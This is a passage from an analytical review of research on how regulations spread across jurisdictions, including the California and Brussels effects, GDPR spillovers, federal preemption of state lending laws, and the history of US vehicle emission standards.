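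In a regression that included all the explanations and several domestic factors, pairs of EU members converged about 3 percentage points more per decade than other pairs of countries, although this estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score for joining other bodies was associated with about 4 points more convergence, and the same increase in the communication score with about 3.6 points more. Neither measure of competition had a detectable effect.

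Communication between governments affected whether a country had a policy. Its estimated effect on the policy's numerical values was slightly negative, while both measures of harmonization still had a positive effect. Governments that meet frequently seem to copy the idea of a rule, but their numbers converge mainly when a treaty or directive requires it. However, limits on heavy metals in factory discharges converged upward without any binding international rule, and Hungary copied Germany's.

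The effect of harmonization is hard to separate from that of communication, since the scores for both count memberships in largely the same organizations and differ mainly in the weights they use. The 276 pairs are also not independent observations, because when one country changes a policy, its similarity to 23 others changes too. The regression explains similarity, not stringency, and although the researchers found that rules became much stricter while converging, they inferred this from the data on each policy.

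Holzinger and Sommerer estimated how many times a country tightened its standards each year. EU members did so about 39 percent more often than comparable non-members. Trade as a share of the economy and inflows of foreign investment had no clear effect. For process standards alone, the estimate for EU membership was about the same size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

They suspected that competition had worked indirectly. A common rule protects governments from being undercut, so governments and firms that expect such competition may ask for a common rule before it starts. They therefore checked national rules on six limits in the five years before the EU directive that harmonized each one. In five of the six, national limits were already spreading. For example, five of the 24 countries limited nitrogen oxides from large combustion plants in 1983, and 12 did so in 1987, the year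 before the directive.

This pattern fits their explanation but weakens the case that the EU caused the tightening. If national limits were already spreading and growing stricter, some of the later changes would probably have happened without a directive. Holzinger and Sommerer conceded that their data could not show why governments had sought harmonization, and recommended case studies.

Competition between governments may also affect environmental rules less than most other policies. Studies of taxes on capital find that competition drives rates down. Vogel explained the difference by arguing that environmental rules cost most firms too little to affect where they invest. He allowed for a few exceptions, and Xing and Kolstad found some in heavily polluting industries, where lax rules attracted American investment abroad. Lax rules made no significant difference in cleaner industries. An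 average over all industries could therefore hide a race to the bottom in a few of them.

### Vehicle exports and vehicle standards

The California effect depends on whom a country sells to, so a country's total trade is a poor test of it. Perkins and Neumayer therefore measured each developing country's earnings from exporting vehicles and parts, giving more weight to exports to places with strict emission standards. They graded each country's own standard from 0 (no standard, or one weaker than the EU's 1992 Euro 1 standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4).

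In 2008, countries that exported more to markets with strict standards had stricter standards themselves. Among 112 countries, after accounting for income and the number of cars, an increase of one standard deviation in the export measure raised the odds of a standard one step stricter by 90 percent. With that increase, a country with a one-in-three chance of reaching a given step would have nearly an even chance. The same increase in foreign investment in the vehicle industry raised the odds by 45 percent.

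The export result is more reliable than the investment result. It held when Perkins and Neumayer followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each one only with itself, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. The investment result did not hold in that test. Perkins and Neumayer attributed this to gaps in the investment data, which they had filled with zeros. But the investment result also lost statistical significance in the 2008 comparison once they added measures of a country's general openness to trade and investment.

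They also describe a practical limit on selling one version everywhere. Advanced engines and catalytic converters need clean fuel, and refiners mostly improve fuel only when a government requires it. A carmaker may therefore be unable to sell its cleanest model in a country with lax rules, even if making a single model would be cheaper. It would have to persuade the government to change the rules for both cars and fuel.

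Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, examined when countries first adopted a standard strict enough to require catalytic converters, using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Because adoption was rare, Saikawa used a regression method designed for rare events. If the share of a country's car exports going to countries with such standards was 25 percentage points higher, the odds that it would adopt one in a given year were about 56 percent higher. Countries with a weak position in foreign car markets were also more likely to adopt, which Saikawa interpreted as pressure from rival exporters. Pollution from transport, approximated by carbon dioxide emissions, did not predict adoption.

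Saikawa reported that 67 countries, 36 of them developing countries, had adopted these standards without any international duty. The total of 67 is too high, because EU members had to apply the Euro 1 level by 1999. In Saikawa's regression, EU members' odds of adoption were about 17 times those of otherwise similar countries, a far larger difference than any plausible change in export markets would produce.

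China had no such duty. Until the early 1990s its carmakers produced almost entirely for the domestic market, and their few exports went mainly to developing countries without emission standards. Saikawa interviewed managers, researchers and officials in China and learned that firms with the necessary technology had lobbied for the European standards, while domestic firms strongly opposed them. The government, which wanted cleaner air and a more capable car industry, adopted the standards in 2000.

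Saikawa also found that car exports between two countries were roughly twice as large when both had standards as when only the exporter did. This held for richer countries but not for developing countries as a group. The finding does not show that adopting standards caused exports to grow, because a country with a rapidly improving car industry can both sell more abroad and meet a strict standard more easily, and the study had production data for only 25 countries.

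The two studies used different samples and methods, and both found that selling to strict markets was associated with stricter rules at home, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in one dataset. Rules still differed in 2008, when no developing country in Perkins and Neumayer's sample had gone beyond Euro 4 but the United States had a standard that they graded one step higher. The results apply only to new vehicles, because emission limits of this kind do not cover cars already on the road.

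### Labor rights as a process standard

Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, looked for a California effect in workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. These rights are a process standard, and a country generally cannot refuse to import a shirt because its maker dismissed union members. The researchers therefore expected pressure to come from multinational companies, which worry that activists and consumers will campaign against their suppliers.

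One study of labor rights covered 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, using reports by the US State Department, the International Labor Organization and an international union federation. These reports recorded 37 kinds of violation, which the study divided between a score for a country's laws and a score for its practices. For each country, the study then calculated the average score of its export destinations, weighted by how much each one bought.

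If the countries that bought a country's exports scored one point higher on labor law, its own law score was about 0.2 points higher after one year and 0.3 points higher after three. Its total trade made no significant difference. The effect on labor practices was about 0.13 points and appeared only after three years. This effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for influences that affected all countries in a given year.

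Buyers might prefer countries that already protect workers, which would produce the same pattern even if trade had no influence. The researchers tested this by predicting each country's exports from distance, economic size, language and other factors that labor rights are unlikely to affect. Using these predictions in place of actual exports gave similar results. A more serious weakness is that the effect depended partly on comparisons between countries. When the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, they found a significant effect only after leaving out income and population.

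By the same estimate, a country whose customers have weaker laws should end up with weaker laws itself, and a significant minority of the countries sold mainly to places with lower scores. Average scores fell slightly over the period in both developing and rich countries. Greenhill and colleagues argued that pressure was mostly upward because governments rarely rewrite labor laws to make them weaker. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, not a result of the regression.

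Exporting to countries with strict labor laws does not by itself make a country's own labor laws strict. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sold 68 percent of its exports to Belgium. Among the seven countries that the study chose at random as illustrations, the DRC's customers had the strictest labor laws, but its own were the weakest.

Trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions were associated with better labor laws but had no detectable effect on labor practices. Cambodia's textile agreement with the United States, which ran from 1999 to 2004, linked law and practice more closely by making market access depend on inspections as well as on the text of the law. The United States let Cambodia export more clothing in return for enforcing its labor laws, and monitors from the International Labor Organization inspected the factories. Other researchers reported that respect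 for collective rights was high, although firms did not comply fully.

The same gap could exist in environmental policy. Holzinger and colleagues warned that a race to the bottom might still occur in how governments apply their rules.

### The American states

Comparisons among American states avoid some of these difficulties, since the states share a currency, a national market and much of their law. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used state data on pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California when their own costs changed. They found "at best a minor role for California". California's immediate neighbors, in particular, did not appear to follow it.

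This is consistent with the evidence on cars, because spending on pollution control largely reflects process standards, which a large market does little to spread. Spending is also an imperfect measure of stringency. It rises if a state has more heavy industry and falls if equipment becomes cheaper, even when the rules stay the same.

In another article that year, the two economists found that a state's pollution control costs did depend on those of the states it competed with. State governments may therefore respond to their economic competitors without treating California as a leader. The economists' finding is consistent with Engel's survey of state regulators.

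Potoski's *Clean Air Federalism* (2001) tested whether states race to the bottom on air pollution, and Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) tested whether they do so on enforcement. Holzinger and Sommerer reviewed both papers, along with other work on American states, and reported that none found a race to the bottom. States tended to strengthen their programs in response to what citizens wanted.

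The absence of a race to the bottom in enforcement is more informative than its absence in written standards. A state cannot legally set an air standard below the federal minimum, so written standards would look the same whether the minimum had stopped a race or there had never been one. If many states choose to exceed the minimum, that is evidence against strong downward pressure, but it is weak evidence of what the other states would do without the minimum. States have more room to quietly relax inspections and penalties than to weaken written standards.

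Greenstone found that during the first 15 years after the Clean Air Act amendments, counties that failed federal air standards, and so faced stricter rules, lost jobs, capital and output in polluting industries compared with counties that met them. Holzinger and Sommerer point out that such studies show that strict rules can drive business away, but not that governments then weaken their rules.

### Floors and ceilings in the data

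Nearly all of this evidence concerns floors or rules that governments adopted on their own. Of the 40 policies that Holzinger and colleagues studied, international rules prevented countries from going further only for car emissions. For the others, countries could keep stricter rules, and some did. For example, Germany's limits for large combustion plants were stricter than the EU directive required. The estimated effect of EU membership is therefore mainly the effect of joining a system of floors, and this evidence doesn't show that a ceiling would have the same effect.

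Car emissions are the only case in these data that resembles a ceiling, because the EU has fully harmonized its limits since 1989. The EU then tightened them with Euro 1 in 1992, Euro 2 in 1996, Euro 3 in 2000 and Euro 4 in 2005. A common rule that bars stricter national ones can therefore still become stricter if the body in charge keeps revising it. This case does not show whether the limits tightened as quickly as they would have under a floor.

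Cars are also a poor guide to ceilings in general. Carmakers benefit unusually from building one version, and much of the German industry already made cars for the stricter American market. Firms in other industries may have less reason to support repeated tightening of standards.

Data with one entry per country also omit differences within federations. The United States has a single entry, although California has set its own car emission limits for decades. Two federations with the same national rule would receive the same score even if only one allowed its states to set stricter rules.

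## Natural experiments on spillovers and on federal override

Countries that sell to strict markets differ from other countries in many ways, which makes broad comparisons hard to interpret. In a natural experiment, researchers study one rule change that affected some firms or products but not similar ones, and measure both groups before and after the change. Suppose that cars covered by a rule improve from 20 to 24 miles per gallon, while similar cars outside the rule improve from 20 to 22. This suggests that the covered cars would have reached 22 anyway and that the rule added the other 2 miles per gallon.

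Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more plausible if the groups followed similar trends for years beforehand. The method also needs a comparison group that the rule did not affect. Such a group is easy to find when a subsidy affects some car models and not others, but much harder when a law may change websites worldwide.

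### Japan's subsidy and American cars

In 2009 the Japanese government began paying people who bought fuel-efficient new cars between about $700 and $1,500, or 5 to 10 percent of the average price. A model qualified if its fuel economy beat a target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold many of the same models in the United States, along with others they did not offer in Japan. American buyers received no subsidy, so carmakers had no direct reason to improve the shared models in America more than the models they did not sell in Japan.

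*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, compared 94 shared models with 42 models sold only in the United States, using American market data for model years 2003 to 2019. Fuel economy followed similar trends in both groups until 2009. Afterwards the shared models improved by about 8.65 percent more than the others, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 14 percent. Much of the gain came several years after the subsidy began, which fits an industry that redesigns each model only every few years.

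As a further check, the researchers looked at American carmakers, which sold so few cars in Japan that the subsidy gave them little reason to redesign anything. Their shared models did not improve noticeably more than their other models, which makes it less likely that a general trend among internationally sold cars produced the result. The researchers also found similar effects in Germany and India.

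Fuel economy in Japan rose by about 25.2 percent, so roughly a third of the gain carried over to America. The Japanese figure is less certain, because every car in Japan could qualify and the researchers had to use models sold only in America as the comparison group. Even so, the partial transfer suggests that carmakers reused some of the engineering while adapting each model to its market, rather than selling one version everywhere or making two separate ones.

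The effect on emissions was larger in America than at home in Japan. Americans drove an average of 11,218 miles per vehicle in 2009, compared with 3,206 for the Japanese, and they also bought more of the shared models.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Affected vehicles | 2.07 million | 5.40 million |
| Carbon dioxide saved per vehicle each year | 0.16 tonnes | 0.28 tonnes |
| Total saved each year | 0.34 million tonnes | 1.49 million tonnes |

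More than four-fifths of the saving therefore occurred in the United States. Ito and colleagues then built a model of both markets in which rival cars could also change. In the model, the annual saving was 0.75 million tonnes in Japan and 2.27 million in the United States, so three-quarters of the total was still abroad. Unsubsidized cars in Japan became slightly less efficient, while other cars in America became slightly more efficient. Both calculations leave out any extra driving people do because each mile costs less, so the actual savings were probably smaller.

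The size of the saving abroad is specific to this case because it depends on how much Americans drive. A subsidy also differs from a safety requirement because it pays for the improvement and gives no firm a reason to leave the market. American buyers value fuel economy, so carmakers could recover some of the cost of improving the American versions. They would have less reason to extend a safety feature that buyers cannot see and will not pay for.

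### Privacy rights and website design

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it or have it deleted, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover. It covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that target people there, but generally not an American company's dealings with an American customer. When Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms for users everywhere, many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect.

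In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, about half of them aimed at Americans, roughly weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew by 16.7 percent on average and the European ones by 59.6 percent. Frankenreiter had both an American and a European policy for 67 services, and about half of these services added noticeably more new text to the European one.

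Longer policies do not necessarily give users more rights. Pinterest changed its policy for everyone but offered some of the new rights only to Europeans. Frankenreiter therefore used hand-coded scores of how many of nine GDPR requirements the policies of 150 American websites met for European and for American visitors. By October 2018, 52 websites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans but only 10 did for Americans, and the average scores were 2.98 and 1.23. There was some spillover, because 44 websites had improved their terms for Americans since April, while 10 had made them worse.

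Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Filling the Void*. They found that 75 percent of the firms they studied used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. A single policy can give different rights to people in different places, as Pinterest's did. A firm that ignores the GDPR will also use the same policy for everyone. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 websites did not give Europeans better terms, but many of them offered few of the required rights to anyone. The 75 percent figure therefore shows how often firms used one text, not how often Americans received European protection. Davis acknowledged in the interview that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR.

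The researchers also disagree about why some firms extended the rights. Frankenreiter reasoned that if firms did so to avoid the cost of separate treatment, large websites should be less likely to extend them, because they can spread the cost of a second system over more users. But in a small sample of 70 websites that had strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to give Americans the same rights. The share of visitors from the EU made no detectable difference. Dating and adult websites were especially likely to extend the rights, probably because their customers care about privacy. Frankenreiter suggested that the largest companies may also have hoped to discourage new American regulation.

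Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found some support for the cost explanation, since firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide. But the strongest predictor was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggested that European staff and in-house lawyers persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. The GDPR covers data handled in connection with a European branch, and in 2018 nobody knew exactly how far that reached, so some firms may also have extended the rights in case the law required it.

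Companies can also withdraw rights they granted voluntarily. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase personal information. By January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. Web pages often contact other companies' servers to load advertisements, videos or tools that measure traffic. Some of these servers place a cookie, a small file used to recognize the browser later. The researchers counted these contacts on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

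| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU website, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Website elsewhere, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Website elsewhere, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a small spillover. These websites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a drop of 2.2 percent is about a third of one domain. By mid-November the number of contacts had risen well above its earlier level. Contacts that set cookies returned to their earlier level and then dropped again after October, around the time Safari and Firefox restricted tracking cookies.

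This study has no clean comparison group, because websites anywhere could have reacted to the GDPR, so Peukert and colleagues relied on the timing of the change and allowed for existing trends. They considered whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which became public in March 2018, could explain the decline, but contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. Some websites in the last row may have had European visitors that the researchers did not detect, because they inferred each audience from web addresses, languages and traffic rankings.

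Most of the change came from less popular websites. Large sites can better afford a separate European version, so this fits the cost explanation better than Frankenreiter's results do. The decline also affected suppliers of tracking and advertising tools unequally. Google served fewer websites, but its market share rose because its rivals lost more.

### The cost of a separate version

A company weighs the cost of selling the strict version everywhere against the cost of making a second version, which differs greatly between cars and privacy rights. A second version of a car can require new engineering, separate testing and changes on the assembly line. To offer a right to delete data only in some places, a company may need just a sentence in its policy and a way to identify where a customer lives. Changes to a website's structure fall in between. Some sites show different cookies to visitors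 from different places, but a small company may find it easier to remove a tracking tool for everyone.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the car study, because it compares models that responded to the same subsidy. Ito and colleagues found larger gains in America for models built mainly in one place and shipped to several markets, and smaller gains for models whose Japanese and American versions already differed. If the two versions had differed by about 20 percent in fuel economy, the gain in America was roughly 4 percentage points smaller than for a model with identical versions. The result for place of production is less certain because it is on the edge of statistical significance.

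The contrast between cars and websites is weaker evidence because the two industries differ in other ways. Many online companies earn money from personal data, so giving every American the right to withhold or erase it could reduce revenue from each user. Websites may therefore have faced both a high cost of extending the strict rule and a low cost of treating users separately. Frankenreiter's data do not separate the effects of these two costs.

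Spillovers can also spread rules that many people would not want. In a short ProMarket article, Frankenreiter pointed out that the cost pressure that leads a company to offer better privacy everywhere could also lead it to censor speech everywhere.

### Federal override of state lending laws

The evidence on federal override comes mainly from mortgages. By the end of 2007, about thirty American states had laws against predatory lending, according to White, Reid and colleagues in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*. These laws targeted loans on terms that put borrowers at high risk of default or drained the value of their homes. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, concluded that federal law displaced parts of Georgia's statute for those banks. In early 2004 it issued a rule that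 freed national banks from state laws on the terms of credit. Other lenders in the same states still had to obey those laws.

The OCC's rule created an unusually good natural experiment because researchers could compare loans before and after 2004, national banks with other lenders, and states that had these laws with states that did not. Suppose risky loans rose from 10 to 18 percent of national banks' lending in states with the laws, and from 15 to 19 percent in states without them, an extra rise of 4 percentage points. If the same comparison for other lenders shows an extra rise of 1 point, that point probably reflects something else that happened in the states with the laws, and the estimated effect of the override is 3 points.

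Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) made comparisons of this kind in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, using a large sample of nonprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that lenders had bundled and sold to private investors. In states with antipredatory lending laws, the quality of loans from national banks worsened after the federal override, and the risk of default rose. Quercia told National Mortgage Professional, a trade publication, that the state laws had worked and that the exempted lenders had used their freedom.

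Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, found that national banks significantly increased their use of two loan features after the override. One was the prepayment penalty, a fee for paying off a loan early, which makes it expensive to switch to a better loan. The other was negative amortization, in which the monthly payment does not cover the interest and the debt grows. The 2015 draft compared national banks with other lenders and with lenders in states that had no such laws. The published version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, compares national banks in states with the laws to national banks in states without them, and reports the same increase in prepayment penalties.

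In counties where national banks had a larger share of the market, competitors not covered by the override responded by using riskier terms too, within the limits of state law. Di Maggio and colleagues concluded that deregulation had set off a "race to the bottom" among financially distressed lenders. This race was between firms rather than governments. State legislatures had not weakened their laws, but borrowers in those states received less protection.

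This competition may also have led lenders still under state law to loosen their terms. If so, they were not an unaffected comparison group, and subtracting their change would make the effect of the override look smaller than it was. Comparing national banks across states largely avoids that problem, but makes it more likely that other differences between the states affect the estimate.

Raw market shares point the same way. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in the states where they had faced stricter laws, their largest increase. The figures do not show how much of the rise the override caused, because national banks could also have gained share by buying other lenders or as their competitors shrank.

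The rise in defaults may not have come only from worse loan terms. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) treats the override as an increase in credit supply and uses differences in national banks' market share to study its effects on house prices and the local economy. If easier credit raises house prices and they later fall, even borrowers with ordinary loans may default. The override could still have caused those defaults, but a law limiting particular loan terms might not have prevented all of them.

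The OCC defended the override by arguing that varied state laws imposed heavy compliance costs, especially on smaller banks operating in several states. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004) examined how bank shares responded to the agency's announcements and found a pattern consistent with a heavier burden on smaller multistate companies. Whalen also found little sign that investors expected state-chartered banks to suffer, since the shares of the smaller ones tended to rise. But share prices measure expected profit, not the welfare of borrowers, and investors could have expected banks to gain from lower legal costs, riskier lending or both.

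The lending studies are direct evidence that a federal ceiling can lower protection in strict states when it replaces their limits with laxer ones. They do not show what happens when the federal rule is close to the strictest state's level. Such a rule would have given new protection to borrowers in states without predatory lending laws. The effect was also larger than it might otherwise have been because lenders in 2004 could easily sell risky mortgages to investors. In an industry where firms have little to gain from weaker protection, removing a state rule might change much less.

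### State limits under a national average

A federal rule can weaken the effect of stricter state laws without displacing them. The United States sets a minimum fuel economy that each carmaker must meet on average across the cars it sells nationwide, so a carmaker can sell less efficient cars in some states if it sells more efficient ones in others. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) examines how this federal standard interacts with state limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions per mile.

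Suppose a carmaker sells 400,000 cars a year in strict states and 600,000 elsewhere. Federal law limits its cars to an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and the strict states then set a limit of 270 for the cars sold there. The table uses grams per mile because they are simple to average across a fleet.

| Situation | Strict states | Other states | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
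| Carmaker at the federal limit, no state limit | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| State limit of 270 added | 270 | 320 | 300 |
| State limit of 270, with federal law counting the strict states' cars separately | 270 | 300 | 288 |
| Carmaker already well below the federal limit, no state limit | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| State limit of 270 added | 270 | 280 | 276 |

In the second row, the strict states cut emissions by 30 grams per mile on 400,000 cars. The carmaker can then let emissions rise by 20 grams per mile on the other 600,000 and still meet the federal average. It has a reason to do so if the federal limit had kept it from selling as many large, powerful cars as buyers wanted. If every car travels 10,000 miles a year, annual emissions fall by 120,000 tonnes in the strict states and rise by 120,000 tonnes in the others. The leakage rate, which is the rise elsewhere as a share of the cut in the strict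 states, is 100 percent.

In the last row, leakage is zero because the carmaker could already sell dirtier cars in the other states and had chosen not to. A market with both kinds of carmaker falls in between. If half of the strict states' saving came from companies at the federal limit, and those companies offset all of their share in other states, the leakage rate would be 50 percent. It could be higher if companies can trade credits, because a carmaker with surplus credits can sell them to one that would otherwise exceed the federal limit. When the industry as a whole is at the federal limit, trading could raise leakage to 100 percent.

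Selling the strict version everywhere does not necessarily solve the problem. If the carmaker in the second row sold its 270-gram cars in all states, it would have 30 grams per mile to spare and could add heavier models until its average was back at 300, even though the individual models had improved in every state.

Whether leakage occurs therefore depends on how close carmakers are to the national limit. The Japanese subsidy appears to have increased fuel economy in America partly because the federal standard was not constraining carmakers. The passenger car standard had stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon since 1990. By 2009 the industry exceeded it by 17 percent for domestic cars and 23 percent for imported ones, and Toyota's imported cars averaged 39.4 miles per gallon. Ito and colleagues used these figures to justify leaving the standard out of their model.

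That reasoning is strongest for the first few years. Companies could trade credits from 2011, and new standards took effect in 2012, while the study's data run to model year 2019. If the new standards did restrict some carmakers, the gains in shared models could have let the industry sell more of its inefficient cars, and the saving in America would be smaller than the researchers estimated. Their comparison would miss much of this, because it measures how much the shared models improved relative to others, not the change in the industry's total emissions.

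The leakage arithmetic applies to rules that limit an average or a total, such as a national cap on pollution with tradable permits, but not to a rule that every unit must satisfy. If one state requires an extra safety device in every car, a manufacturer earns no credit that would let it remove a device somewhere else. Full leakage cancels the benefit of a state limit on carbon dioxide because the gas does the same damage wherever a car emits it. With local air pollution, the strict states would still have cleaner air, but the other states would have dirtier air.

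Congress or a federal agency could prevent the offset by counting cars from strict states separately, as in the third row of the table, or by tightening the national average by the amount that the state limits should achieve, from 300 to 288 in this example. Either change would keep a common national minimum and let the strict states' extra effort reduce the total.

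## Automobile emission standards since the 1960s

Since the 1960s, American lawmakers and regulators have repeatedly changed how uniform car emission rules are, while the product and the companies have stayed largely the same. This makes it possible to check whether national standards became stricter or looser after each change. The rules limit pollutants that cause smog or are directly toxic, mainly hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and more recently greenhouse gases, mostly carbon dioxide. Carmakers control the first group with equipment such as catalytic converters, but they cut carbon dioxide mainly by making cars that burn less fuel, so a carbon dioxide limit works much like a fuel economy standard.

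### One federal rule with one exception

In 1959 California told its health department to set limits on car exhaust, and during the 1960s its regulators wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). From the 1966 model year, the state limited exhaust from new cars sold there to 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. Other states began to consider their own limits. Carmakers, which had resisted regulation, then asked for one federal rule, as the theory of industry demand for federal law predicts. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965, and the first ones, for 1968 models, used California's numbers, which raised the national standard from no limit to that of the strictest state.

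The 1965 law left states free to set stricter standards, but Congress took most of that freedom away in the Air Quality Act of 1967. Early discussions favored preempting all fifty states, but California's delegation negotiated an exception, citing the state's severe smog and its experience in regulating cars. One member, John Moss, argued that California offered the nation "a unique laboratory" for developing control devices.

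The exception is now in section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which the U.S. Code's *State standards* (2021) sets out. The section first forbids every state to adopt or enforce any emission standard for new motor vehicles. It then requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for any state that had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had. To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of health and welfare as the federal ones. EPA must refuse if it finds any of the following:

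- California's determination is arbitrary and capricious.
- California does not need "such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), the provision that governs EPA's own standards and makes it consider technical feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

In 1977 Congress added the words "in the aggregate", which let California relax one limit in order to tighten another. In the 1980s the state allowed 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against the federal 3.4, because it wanted a much tighter limit on nitrogen oxides. Congress also provided in 1977 that a car covered by California's standards complies with federal law if it meets those standards. Otherwise, cars that met only California's carbon monoxide limit would have violated the federal one.

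Congress added section 177 in the same year. The U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* (2001) allows another state to adopt California's standards if it has an approved plan for areas with unhealthy air, its standards are identical to California's, and both states adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. In 1990 Congress also forbade these states to restrict the sale of cars certified in California, or to do anything that would make manufacturers build a "third vehicle".

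Any model year can therefore have at most two standards. If the federal limit is 10 and California's is 6, Oregon may choose 10 or 6, but not 8 or 4. Other states can exceed the federal standard only by adopting California's, so the stricter standard's share of the market depends on how many states adopt it. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations.

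California can depart from federal emission standards only as far as EPA allows. EPA approved almost all of the more than 100 requests California made after 1967, but it denied one in 2008 and withdrew one approval in 2019, both over greenhouse gases.

### Smog limits from 1970 to 2004

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90 percent in emissions from new cars, to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. No state had limits this strict in force, so California's market did not raise the national level this time. In *Regulatory emission limits for mobile sources and the Porter hypothesis*, a survey paid for by the catalyst makers' association, Franckx (2014) reports that EPA and Congress postponed the 1975 and 1976 deadlines several times because carmakers lacked the technology, and that Congress delayed and relaxed some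 of the limits in 1977. It raised the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

Federal limits then hardly changed until 1990. California kept going, as its limits on nitrogen oxides show.

| Model year | Federal limit, grams per mile | California limit, grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1985 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 1996 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The long pause fits Buzbee's argument about ceilings, because only one state could respond to new evidence while the federal rule did not change. The later rows fit his other expectation, that federal regulators adopt what a strict state has already tried. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress set a nitrogen oxides limit of 0.4 grams from 1994, which California had already reached.

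The 1990 amendments also barred EPA from tightening these limits again before the 2004 model year. Limits still became stricter nationwide before then, because other states could copy California. California had adopted a stricter program for low-emission vehicles in 1990, and smoggy northeastern states moved to adopt it under section 177. Carmakers offered to sell cleaner cars across the country if most of those states did not adopt California's program. This led to the National Low Emission Vehicle Program of 1997, which Franckx describes as an attempt to apply California's program nationwide. It halved the nitrogen oxides limit to 0.2 grams. From 2004 EPA phased in a replacement that required each manufacturer's fleet to average 0.07 grams.

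This episode is probably the clearest success of the two-standard design. Federal law had fixed the national limit for a decade, but the prospect that more states would copy the stricter standard persuaded companies to cut emissions below that limit voluntarily.

### The national greenhouse gas program of 2009

In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring lower greenhouse gas emissions from new cars. Under the regulations that followed, the limit for cars and small trucks was to fall from 323 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in the 2009 model year to 205 grams in 2016. There was no federal limit. California asked for a waiver in 2005, and EPA refused in 2008, reasoning that greenhouse gases spread evenly around the globe and so California did not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

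EPA reversed itself in 2009, although the statute had not changed. It now asked whether California needed its own vehicle program as a whole, which the state's smog plainly justified, rather than whether it needed each standard in the program. The Supreme Court had held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In December 2009, EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to set federal limits.

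The federal government, California and the carmakers then agreed on the National Program. The Congressional Research Service lists three main terms. EPA would grant a waiver for California's next set of standards, covering model years 2017 to 2025. California would accept cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own. The carmakers would drop their lawsuit against California's rules.

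The first federal carbon dioxide standards, issued in 2010, set a target of a fleet average of 250 grams per mile for the 2016 model year. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,890 grams of carbon dioxide, so the target was equivalent to about 35.5 miles per gallon. The second set, issued in 2012, tightened the standards by about 5 percent a year, to an expected 46.7 miles per gallon by 2025, according to a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

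National standards became much stricter. Cars sold in states with no greenhouse gas rule had to meet limits close to California's, while California accepted slightly looser limits in the early years. A single national target also removed the leakage that nested state and federal averages can cause.

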